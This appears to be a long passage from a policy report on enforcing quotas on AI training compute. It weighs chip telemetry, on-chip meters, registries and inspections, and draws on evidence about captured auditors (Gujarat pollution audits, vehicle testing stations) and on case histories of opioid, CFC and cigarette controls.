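The maker designs the chip, installs its key and writes its software, so it largely controls how well the method works. A maker that preferred not to find missing chips could run too few servers, accept very rough location estimates, or take no action when a chip stopped responding. A regulator could prevent much of this by running the servers and receiving the chips' responses itself.

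Location also matters less for a quota than for an export control. Knowing that a chip is in Malaysia may show that nobody has smuggled it to China, but it does not show who is renting the chip or how much compute they have used.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, a free service from Nvidia, collects data on how chips are running as well as where they are. The operator of a data centre installs a small program on each server. The program reads the chips' workload, power use, temperature, memory traffic and errors, and sends the figures to an Nvidia cloud service, where the operator can view them. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence mainly as a way to find faulty or idle chips.

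The service can also check that a chip is genuine. Every day, or on request, the chip measures its own firmware (its built-in software), signs the result and sends it to Nvidia, which compares it with the expected values. A pass means nobody has altered the firmware, but it doesn't show what the chip has been computing. The check works on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

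The program's most valuable feature for a quota is that it can run in a privately owned data centre, where no cloud provider keeps records. The program's workload figures could support the same empirical estimate of compute that a provider would make.

However, Nvidia did not design the service for enforcement. When Nvidia announced the software, it said that use was optional, that customers would install it and manage its data, and that it could not change how a chip operates. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it. An operator with something to hide can decline the service, except where Nvidia makes enrolment a condition of partnership.

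Nvidia has published the program's source code, so outsiders can check what it collects, but the code does not show what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. Nvidia could make the service less useful for monitoring by dropping a measurement from a later version or by ignoring servers that stop reporting. It would have a commercial reason to do so if customers came to see the service as a way of reporting them to the government.

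### Nvidia's objections to mandatory controls

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia argued against any legal requirement for built-in controls. It said its chips neither have nor should have a way for others to disable them remotely, and pointed out that the chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (2025) reports that Nvidia called such features "permanent flaws" and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

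Nvidia also had sales in China to protect. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before over suspected tracking functions in the H20, a chip it sold there, and Nvidia published its statement in English and Chinese.

The security argument is strong against a remote off-switch, because hostile governments would try to steal a secret key that could disable millions of chips. The argument is much weaker against a reporting requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of a US bill on location checks, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. Fleet Intelligence already reports on chips but cannot control them. Reporting creates some risk, because a database of the world's AI chips would be valuable to spies, but Nvidia already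 accepts a version of that risk for customers who enrol.

### Meters and licences inside the chip

A meter on the chip would count operations wherever the chip was and whoever owned it. The H100 already contains counters for operations, memory access and power, which engineers use to find faults. Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined owner, because software can access them and nobody designed them to resist tampering. They might be good enough for domestic rules in data centres whose operators cooperate.

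For stronger metering, Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that inspects everything entering and leaving the chip. These "guarantee processors" could exchange signed messages and add up their counts, then certify that a model had used less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. This would largely solve the aggregation problem for chips that had the device. A run spread over two clouds and a private data centre would produce one total, and no supplier would need to see the others' records.

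The same hardware could enforce a quota directly. A chip would need a digital licence that expired after a set time or amount of computing, and its owner would have to get a new one to continue. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Another design spreads 10,000 small locks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the locks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so chip space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

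No chip maker sells anything like this for governance. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which shows that licences can control a chip, though not that they would withstand a hostile government. Ansari reports an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would come into general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and the millions of chips sold before then would not have them.

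Whoever issues the licences decides who may compute. If the chip maker issued them, it would be rationing its own customers, the conflict of interest that the hardware was supposed to avoid. If the US government issued them, it could switch off data centres in other countries, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues suggest that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together could set the rules.

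The maker could still undermine the system when building the chips, for instance by including a meter that undercounts or a weak lock. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design open for anyone to examine and the supply chain monitored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on a chip's own features. It describes separate devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips to record network traffic or power use. These would depend less on the chip maker's honesty, but Baker and colleagues expect both kinds of technology to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

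### Registries and inspections

A chip registry requires much less new technology. It would give every advanced chip an identity and record each change of owner and location, from manufacture to destruction. The main difficulty is chips sold before the registry began. Inspectors need an address as well as an owner's name, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with legal powers should do better.

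Once the registry lists chips by building, inspectors can test it without relying on the supplier. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips and 500 of them have gone elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The visit would not reveal unregistered chips. To find those, the regulator could compare the number of chips the foundry made with the number the designer registered.

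Distributed training makes these records more important. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Rahman simulated training spread over many sites and found that it could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds at added cost. Rahman concluded that chip registries, combined with inspections, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work, would make monitoring possible again. If this is right, a state cannot rely on cloud providers and large visible data centres alone, and the chip makers' sales records become essential.

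Inspections take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new hardware, so they could begin soon. But Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Missing information and missing incentive

One way to test whether fining a supplier for missing a violation would help is to give an independent auditor all the data the supplier had or could have collected at reasonable cost. If the auditor can find the violation, the supplier lacked an incentive to find it, which a fine could provide. If the auditor can't, a fine would have achieved nothing because the supplier didn't have enough information to find the violation.

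| Failure | What was missing | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A provider does not add up one customer's chip-hours | Incentive | Penalties and audits of invoices |
| A provider accepts a doubtful claim that a job is inference | Mostly incentive | Penalties for skipping the checks |
| A classifier cannot separate reinforcement learning from inference | Information | Legal definitions, customer declarations and research |
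| A provider cannot see what its customer uses elsewhere | Information | A shared register |
| A provider cannot tell whether two jobs trained the same model | Information | Access by an inspector, or confidential computing |
| A chip maker does not follow up when chips stop reporting | Incentive | Penalties, or reports sent directly to the state |
| A chip has no secure meter | Information now, incentive over several years | A legal duty to develop one |

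The last row shows how one problem can turn into the other. Nvidia cannot read a meter that its chips lack, even under threat of a fine, but whether its chips have one in 2034 depends largely on what the company chooses or has to develop before then. A chip maker that is liable only for what it knows would have good reason to leave the meter out.

Fining a cloud provider for what a customer does elsewhere would also encourage the needless refusals and reports described earlier. The state would do better to set up the shared register first and then penalise providers that fail to consult it or to record their own sales in it.

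## Field experiments and statistical studies of inspectors paid by the inspected

A shared register and accurate meters help only if the people who read them report what they find. The theory of collusion predicts that monitors will often stay silent when they are paid by the companies they inspect. Researchers have tested this in other industries, most thoroughly in an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

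### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm. Auditors visit in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules limited each team to 15 factories a year and each firm to three years in a row at the same factory, and they allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

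The regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit reports unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

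Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 to choose and pay their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A common fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
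- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories outside the reform, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

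### Honest reports and actual pollution

For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors who invented readings apparently preferred ones that complied but were not suspiciously low.

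The table gives the main results for all pollutants. The row on false reports uses data from the last season of audits, and the other two rows use a survey from about six months later. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Old system | Change under the reform | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | −23.4 points | −31.0 to −15.8 |
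| Average pollution, in standard deviations | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Readings truly within the limit | 57.3% | +2.7 points | −2.6 to +8.0 |

Under the old system, about 44% of the colleges' readings broke the limit, and auditors hid roughly two-thirds of these violations. Under the reform they hid about one in seven. (This calculation assumes that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as a violation.)

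Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at the factories in the reform than at those that paid them directly, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

The evidence that factories polluted less is weaker, because part of the difference comes from extremely high readings at a few factories outside the reform. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is of borderline statistical significance. Duflo and colleagues believe the high readings were genuine, because the same factories had poor records before.

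The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. If a state enforced a compute quota in the same way, honest reports might end the largest violations, but developers could still exceed their limits slightly.

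About 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit in the first year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for this. The reform did not significantly change that share. A regulator enforcing a compute quota would need to treat a missing report as seriously as a reported violation, or the developers with the most to hide could choose not to file.

### Which part of the reform worked

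The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they thought some parts would fail alone. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher pay and still report whatever the factory wanted. Even with repeat checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would have a reason to please the factories that might hire them again.

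Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the factories in the reform had been falling, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09) when accuracy pay started. This suggests that auditors became more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was fairly high. This fits Becker and Stigler's argument that well-paid enforcers stay honest because they could lose their jobs. A government that copied the common fund without the repeat checks could not expect the results seen in Gujarat.

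Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Competition among vehicle-testing stations

The Gujarat experiment changed who hired the monitor. In New York, drivers can have their cars' emissions tested at any licensed private garage, so researchers can see what happens when monitors compete for customers. The state licenses the garages and fixes the price of the test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere.

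Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, then compared pass rates after adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.026. About 7% of cars failed, so with one more competitor nearby, a station passed roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

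Bennett and colleagues used a change in the rules between model years to test whether places with many garages simply had cleaner cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, which made this way of cheating harder. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Cheating would explain such a sharp difference, but cleaner cars would not.

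Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby competitor, a much larger effect than at ordinary stations. This is hard to explain, and suggests that areas with many stations differ in ways the statistics do not fully capture. The researchers accept that their results do not definitively prove that competition causes leniency, because garages choose where to open.

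Stations do have a clear commercial motive to pass cars, however. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. The station could lose far more than the price of a test, because most stations also repair cars. Repairs and servicing for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost about $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep half of that as gross profit. A cloud provider that enforces a quota also risks losing the customer's future business.

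New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The new stations had few regular customers, and 40% of them closed within a year. Neoclouds also depend on a few customers, so a regulator with limited staff might inspect them first. Competition had no clear effect on inspections of luxury cars, probably because their owners were less likely to switch garages.

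The difference between older and newer cars suggests another remedy, which is to give the monitor less discretion. A cloud provider competing for customers would find it easier to accept a doubtful claim that a job is inference than to misstate chip-hours on an invoice. Competition would therefore weaken a quota on all chip-hours less than a quota on training alone. But the chip-hour quota would also restrict a lot of computing that the government might not want to limit.

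But tighter rules or fewer competitors would not remove all the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect of one more garage within 0.2 miles is small by comparison, but it understates the total effect of competition because drivers can travel much further to find a lenient garage.

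Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes similar evidence from Chopra and co-authors, who found that carmakers cheated more on emissions when they faced fiercer competition. This work concerns manufacturers' own products, so it is weaker evidence about monitors.

But competition does not always favour lenient monitors. In a separate paper on the Gujarat audit market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some factories may have wanted a report that others would believe. A developer might value a strict cloud provider for the same reason if investors or insurers required proof of compliance.

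### Who pays for factory audits

Large clothing and electronics brands hire private auditors to check for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe conditions at their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) used this variation to study 16,795 audits that one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

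When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer. These figures compare audits of the same factory at different times, which rules out permanent differences between factories as an explanation but not temporary ones, since nobody assigned the payer at random. Brands usually decided who paid, and the auditing company's managers told the researchers that a factory's record did not influence the decision.

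The 8% is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things. Short and colleagues had no repeat inspections, so they could count only the violations that auditors reported. Auditors may have missed or hidden many others even when the brand paid. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a standard for working conditions, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

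The auditors also worked for the same large company regardless of who paid, and the factories in the study may not have been able to choose a more lenient firm. Changing only the source of payment may therefore achieve much less than Gujarat's full reform. The 7% gap between mixed-gender and all-male audit teams was almost as large as the gap between payers. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member added about 0.14 violations to the team's report.

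A paying customer may have more influence when more business is at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose. A cloud provider would lose far more business if one large developer left than an audit firm would if one factory did.

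Even accurate reports may not change what companies do. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) consider it unclear whether brands' codes of conduct and monitoring generally improve working conditions, and try to identify when they do.

### A compute meter with an independent reader

A state could apply Gujarat's reform to a compute quota by taking measurement away from suppliers. Cloud providers and the owners of large data centres would pay into a common fund. A public agency would assign each site an independent meter reader at random, and the supplier could neither replace the reader nor negotiate the fee. The reader would collect billing records, chip counters and power readings, and send the totals directly to the agency.

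A second organisation would repeat a random 20% of the readings. With quarterly readings, a reader who falsified all four in a year would face a 59% chance that at least one would be repeated. The agency would pay a bonus to readers whose figures matched, and dismiss those whose figures were repeatedly too low.

Repeat checks could work better for compute than for pollution. A factory's emissions may change between the audit and the repeat visit, so a single difference does not prove that the auditor lied. A data centre's records for March, however, should be the same in April. For repeat checks to work, the supplier must preserve the original logs in a form it cannot alter, and the agency would need to check separately that it has done so.

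The cost would be small compared with spending on chips. Suppose 500 data centres each needed $1 million of readings and repeat checks a year. The total of $500 million would be about 0.2% of what hyperscale companies spend on Nvidia products in a year, at the rate of the October 2026 quarter. (The number of sites and the cost per site are invented.)

The agency could also look for a cluster of reported totals just below the limit, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But developers can control the size of a training run much more precisely than a factory can control its emissions, and an honest developer might well plan a run at 99% of the cap. Such a cluster would be suspicious only if it did not also appear in the repeat readings.

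### Where the comparison with compute fails

Most of the Gujarat factories burned lignite, a type of coal. A cloud provider is more like the merchant who sold them the lignite than like their auditor. An auditor who reports a violation may lose a fee of a few hundred dollars, which a common fund can replace. A supplier that refuses an order loses the profit on the sale, which was $420 million in the earlier example of 1,000 servers. No fund could reasonably compensate suppliers for every sale that a quota forbids.

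Randomly assigning cloud providers to developers is also impractical. A developer cannot move its work to whichever provider the state picks, because providers have different chips, networks and spare capacity, and contracts often last for years. Some developers would have to hand their most valuable models to a direct competitor. The state therefore has to let developers choose their providers, though it can still randomly assign the inspectors who measure compute use.

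Finding enough independent inspectors could be difficult. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, and the work required ordinary laboratory skills. Few people understand large AI clusters, and many of them work for suppliers or developers or may hope to do so later. Because there are only a few very large customers to monitor, the same inspectors would also return repeatedly to the same companies. Short and colleagues found that such repeat visits were associated with fewer reported violations.

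Bribes could also be much larger under a compute quota. The Gujarat study covered factories with less than about $2 million of capital, and the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy payments was 17,500 rupees, or $350. A developer that expected to gain billions of dollars from a forbidden run could offer a reader far more than any plausible bonus. The experiment shows that independent payment and repeat checks can make monitors much more honest when the stakes are modest. For a compute quota, the state would also need criminal penalties for readers who take bribes, and would have to keep the second reader's identity secret until the visit.

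Regulators can reduce the harm from pollution by cleaning up the worst factories, even if auditors still hide one violation in seven. A strict cap on AI training meant to prevent a catastrophe would need a much lower rate of missed violations.

Even with independent readers, the supplier would still have to refuse orders. The readers could tell the state that a developer had reached its limit, and the state could order the provider to cut the developer off, much as Gujarat's regulator ordered utilities to disconnect factories. The provider would then risk a penalty for disobeying a specific instruction, which is easier to prove than a failure to notice a violation. For chips sold outright, the state would have to tell the supplier to refuse the sale before delivery.

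## Case histories: opioids, CFCs, cigarettes and bank reporting

Governments have asked drug wholesalers, chemical producers, cigarette makers and banks to help enforce limits on business they profited from. These four regimes resemble a compute quota in useful ways, but they are not a random sample. Failures leave far more evidence than successes because they lead to lawsuits and official inquiries, so these cases may make delegated enforcement look worse than it usually is.

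### Opioid quotas and suspicious orders

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits the supply of opioids by setting a yearly production quota for each drug and requiring manufacturers and distributors to report suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency. It also expects them to hold a suspicious order until they have checked it.

A distributor that refuses a pharmacy's order for painkillers may lose much more than its margin on the pills, because the pharmacy often buys its other medicines from the same distributor. A cloud provider faces the same risk when it refuses a large developer's order for compute.

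The production quota did little to restrain sales. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the DEA authorised more than four times as much oxycodone in 2013 as in 2002. Deaths from opioid overdoses rose by an average of 8% a year between 1999 and 2013. The DEA made no large cut until 2017, when it lowered the oxycodone quota by 25%, and it cut the quota by another 6% in 2018. By law the quota has to cover the country's estimated medical need, so a rise in prescriptions justified a rise in the quota. A compute quota could rise in the same way if officials based it on the industry's own forecasts of demand.

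The reports of suspicious orders were almost useless to the DEA. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to file them, but the agency's central database held reports from only the eight that had agreed to send them to headquarters. The others generally sent theirs to regional offices, which never entered them in the database. When the inspector general asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them. The DEA also kept a separate database of drug shipments, but it often had to wait a year for complete figures. Distributors that ignored the reporting duty therefore had little reason to expect anyone to notice.

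Pharmacies could also hide large purchases by splitting them among several distributors, each of which saw only its own small shipments. Some did so, according to a researcher quoted by the medical news site ReachMD. Attari and colleagues (2024) also blame the DEA's 23 regional divisions, which rarely told one another about suspicious customers. This is the aggregation problem described earlier for training runs split between cloud providers. The DEA failed to overcome it even though it already had every distributor's shipments in one database.

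Medical Xpress' *Exploitation of supply chain monitoring loopholes fueled US opioid epidemic, study finds* (2024) reports early evidence from the same researchers that pharmacy chains with their own distribution centres may have dispensed too many opioids without adequate oversight. This evidence supports the concern about AI developers that supply themselves.

### What opioid distributors paid

McKesson, one of the three largest US drug distributors, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and agreed to improve its monitoring. According to the Justice Department, McKesson's Colorado warehouse then filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. In 2017 the company paid another $150 million.

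Much larger payments came from lawsuits by states and local governments. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen completed a settlement, without admitting wrongdoing, under which they are paying up to $21 billion over 18 years. The table compares the payments with the total revenue reported in the companies' accounts.

| Settlement | Payment | Annual revenue at the time | Payment as a share of one year's revenue |
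|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, 2008 | $13.25 million | $102 billion | 0.01% |
| McKesson, 2017 | $150 million | $199 billion | 0.08% |
| Three distributors, 2022 | about $1.17 billion a year | $684 billion | 0.17% each year |

Comparing these penalties with revenue understates their size, because wholesalers keep only a few cents of each dollar they receive. The three companies together made about $28 billion of gross profit in the year of the settlement, and the annual payment is about 4% of that. Their profit on opioids would be a better comparison, but they do not report it in their accounts.

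The 2022 settlement also addressed why distributors had missed or ignored violations. It requires the three companies to send their data to an independent clearinghouse, which shows each company how much a pharmacy receives from all three. It also bars sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders. A compute quota would need both provisions from the start, since the opioid settlement introduced them only after hundreds of thousands of deaths.

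Manufacturers had useful information too. Mallinckrodt, one of the largest makers of oxycodone, paid $35 million in 2017 over its failure to detect and report suspicious orders. It agreed to monitor its distributors' sales as well as its own, using the records it collected when distributors claimed discounts on pills they had resold. A chip designer may hold similar information in its records of warranty claims, software downloads and rebates to resellers.

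Closing opioid suppliers seems to have worked when the authorities tried it. Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* compared US counties where the authorities closed prescribers, pharmacies or distributors at different times between 2006 and 2014, and found large falls in both opioid supply and deaths. If users had simply moved to other suppliers or more dangerous drugs, deaths should not have fallen so much. But such closures were rare, and the inspector general found that from 2013 the DEA seldom used its power to suspend a company immediately.

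The DEA found it particularly hard to close a large distributor. PBS's *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked* (2023) reports that the agency revoked Morris & Dickson's licence in May 2023, almost four years after a judge recommended it and two days after an Associated Press investigation into the delay. The company settled in 2024 for $19 million and stayed in business. A threat to close a major chip supplier would be even less credible.

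### CFC allowances and the profit from scarcity

CFC limits began with far fewer suppliers. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States when the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, first required production cuts.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) controlled the supply of CFCs with allowances, which companies used up as they produced or imported the chemicals. Under a 1992 rule, the EPA gave companies allowances in proportion to their past production or imports, then reduced the number each year. Companies could trade allowances, but a seller gave up slightly more than the buyer received, so each trade also reduced the total. According to an EPA account of the programme, production and consumption had separate allowances, and only past producers received production allowances.

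The companies received these allowances free, so they stood to keep the quota rent. The EPA estimated that this windfall could total $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion by 2000. Hembra (1989), an official of the congressional audit office (GAO), testified to Congress about whether the EPA had authority to capture this money.

Congress settled the matter with a tax that took effect in January 1990. It began at $1.37 per pound for the most common CFCs, more than the chemicals usually cost, and reached $5.35 in 1995. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group, puts the tax revenue from ozone-depleting chemicals at $360 million in 1990 and more than $1 billion in 1994. Importers also paid tax on goods made with the chemicals, and exporters received a refund, so that foreign manufacturers gained no advantage.

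Hoerner credits the tax with cutting production well below the treaty's limits. If so, the tax probably also captured most of the windfall, because allowances are valuable only when companies want to produce more than the limit permits. But the tax may not have been the only cause of the cuts, since producers also knew that a complete ban was approaching and were investing in substitutes.

CFC makers could sell those substitutes to the same customers. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and later sold replacement coolants. A strict limit therefore reduced demand for one of its products and created demand for another. Nvidia has no obvious substitute to sell that would fall outside a compute quota, so it would have less reason to support a tighter limit.

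### CFC smuggling and measurements of the air

US producers of CFCs appear to have largely stayed within their allowances, and the main violations came from smugglers. The United States ended most CFC production at the start of 1996, but factories in developing countries could continue until 2010, and millions of American cars still needed CFCs for their air conditioners. A commonly quoted estimate puts illegal trade at about 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide in the mid-1990s. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, which were legal to import, or declared that a shipment was only passing through the country.

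The tax increased the reward for smuggling. At $5.35 per pound, a smuggler who brought in 20 tonnes avoided about $236,000 in tax. Anyone who could evade the tax could keep the profit that the state took from lawful producers, and a tax on AI chips would have the same effect.

Producers lost sales to the smugglers and pressed the government to act. Customs officers, environmental investigators and prosecutors began a joint campaign in the mid-1990s that led to many convictions. This fits the prediction that companies will report cheating on a sales quota because the cheating costs them money. It is weaker evidence that they would report one another, since the smugglers were outsiders whose business none of the producers needed.

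CFCs also left evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public. The scientists could detect the rise without honest reports from companies or governments. Computing power has no equivalent measure, since electricity use and satellite images can miss small sites.

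### Cigarette makers and payment on seizure

In the 1990s smugglers sold large quantities of well-known cigarette brands in the European Union without paying tax. Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues (2015) point out in *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* that the manufacturers still profited, because they earned their money when they sold to a trader, whatever the trader did next. The European Community and ten member states sued Philip Morris and other companies in American courts, accusing them of controlling smuggling operations. The courts dismissed the smuggling claims, partly because US courts generally do not enforce foreign tax law.

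Philip Morris settled in 2004. The agreement, which OLAF (2004), the EU's anti-fraud office, has published, made the company pay whenever a member state seized enough of its genuine cigarettes. It worked as follows:

1. A member state seized at least 50,000 cigarettes with a Philip Morris brand, and OLAF notified the company.
2. Philip Morris had 30 days to inspect them and another 30 to report whether they were genuine or counterfeit.
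3. If they were genuine, the company paid the full tax that a lawful sale would have raised, even if it had obeyed every rule in the agreement.
4. Once seizures in a calendar year passed a set baseline, the company paid five times the tax on the excess.

Philip Morris did not have to pay for stolen cigarettes, cigarettes it had made before 2004, or cigarettes a shop had already sold. An independent laboratory could settle disputes over counterfeits.

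This is strict liability triggered by the seized goods, so Philip Morris could not protect itself by remaining ignorant of its buyers' plans.

The agreement also contained something close to a quota. According to the European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016), Philip Morris could sell only to customers it had vetted, and only in amounts that matched retail demand in the intended market. A similar rule for chips would require a seller to compare the number of chips it ships to a country with the number that data centres there could hold.

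### Whether the payments worked

The Commission's main evidence was that seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes fell by about 84%, from 116 million in 2006 to 19 million in 2014. Reported seizures of all cigarettes fell by only about 30% over the same period. The Commission concluded that the agreement had met its objective, although it could not establish that the agreement caused the fall.

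The timing of the figures weakens the case. They begin two years after the agreement, so they do not show how large the problem was beforehand. Seizures also reached 123 million in 2009, slightly more than in 2006, and then fell by 78% in two years. If the payments were responsible, they took five years to have much effect. Smugglers may also have begun moving loads below the 50,000-cigarette threshold. Joossens and colleagues report that the average seizure in Poland in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes.

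The payments were too small to deter much on their own. By February 2016 Philip Morris had paid €68.2 million for seizures, or about €6.8 million a year. The Commission estimated that all cigarette smuggling cost public budgets about €10 billion a year. Joossens and colleagues cite Philip Morris data indicating that its genuine brands made up 21% of illicit cigarettes in 2011, which suggests that smuggling of those brands cost about €2.1 billion a year. The company therefore paid roughly 0.3% of the tax lost on its products.

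A container holds about 10 million cigarettes, on which the tax is around €2 million. At 0.3%, Philip Morris could expect to pay about €6,500 for each container that smugglers brought in, or 1.3 cents per pack, assuming that tax losses match the brand's share of illicit cigarettes. The Commission says a seizure payment was usually several times the profit on the cigarettes, but Philip Morris owed it only on the few that officers seized. The fivefold payment never applied, because the seizures that counted towards the baseline never reached it. The EU later raised the baseline from 90 million cigarettes to 450 million.

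Philip Morris also agreed to pay about $1 billion over 12 years, plus legal fees. This was more than ten times its seizure payments, but the company owed it regardless of how many of its cigarettes smugglers sold, so this part of the deal gave it no financial incentive to control its customers better.

Joossens and colleagues also object that the companies themselves judged which cigarettes were counterfeit. In 2011 Philip Morris classified 92% of seized cigarettes carrying its brands as counterfeit, while a study it had commissioned put the share at 16% among illicit Philip Morris cigarettes smoked in the EU. Until October 2013 no independent laboratory had checked any of the companies' findings under the agreements. The Commission found no evidence of false reports, and one member state checked 124 findings and found no errors. Large seizures may contain a higher share of counterfeits than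 the market as a whole, but the gap between the two figures was wide enough to justify routine independent tests.

The company's other duties could explain more of the fall than the payments do. Philip Morris had to vet its buyers, limit its sales to each market and mark its shipments, and it still had reason to fear further litigation and bad publicity. The data can't separate these influences.

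### Why the Philip Morris agreement ended

The agreement expired in July 2016, and the Commission did not renew it. By then smugglers had replaced much of the branded supply with "cheap whites", cigarettes made legally by little-known companies in one country and smuggled into another. The total number of illicit cigarettes had stayed broadly stable, so the Commission saw no benefit to public health. New EU law also required all manufacturers to make every pack traceable from 2019, with no need for a private agreement.

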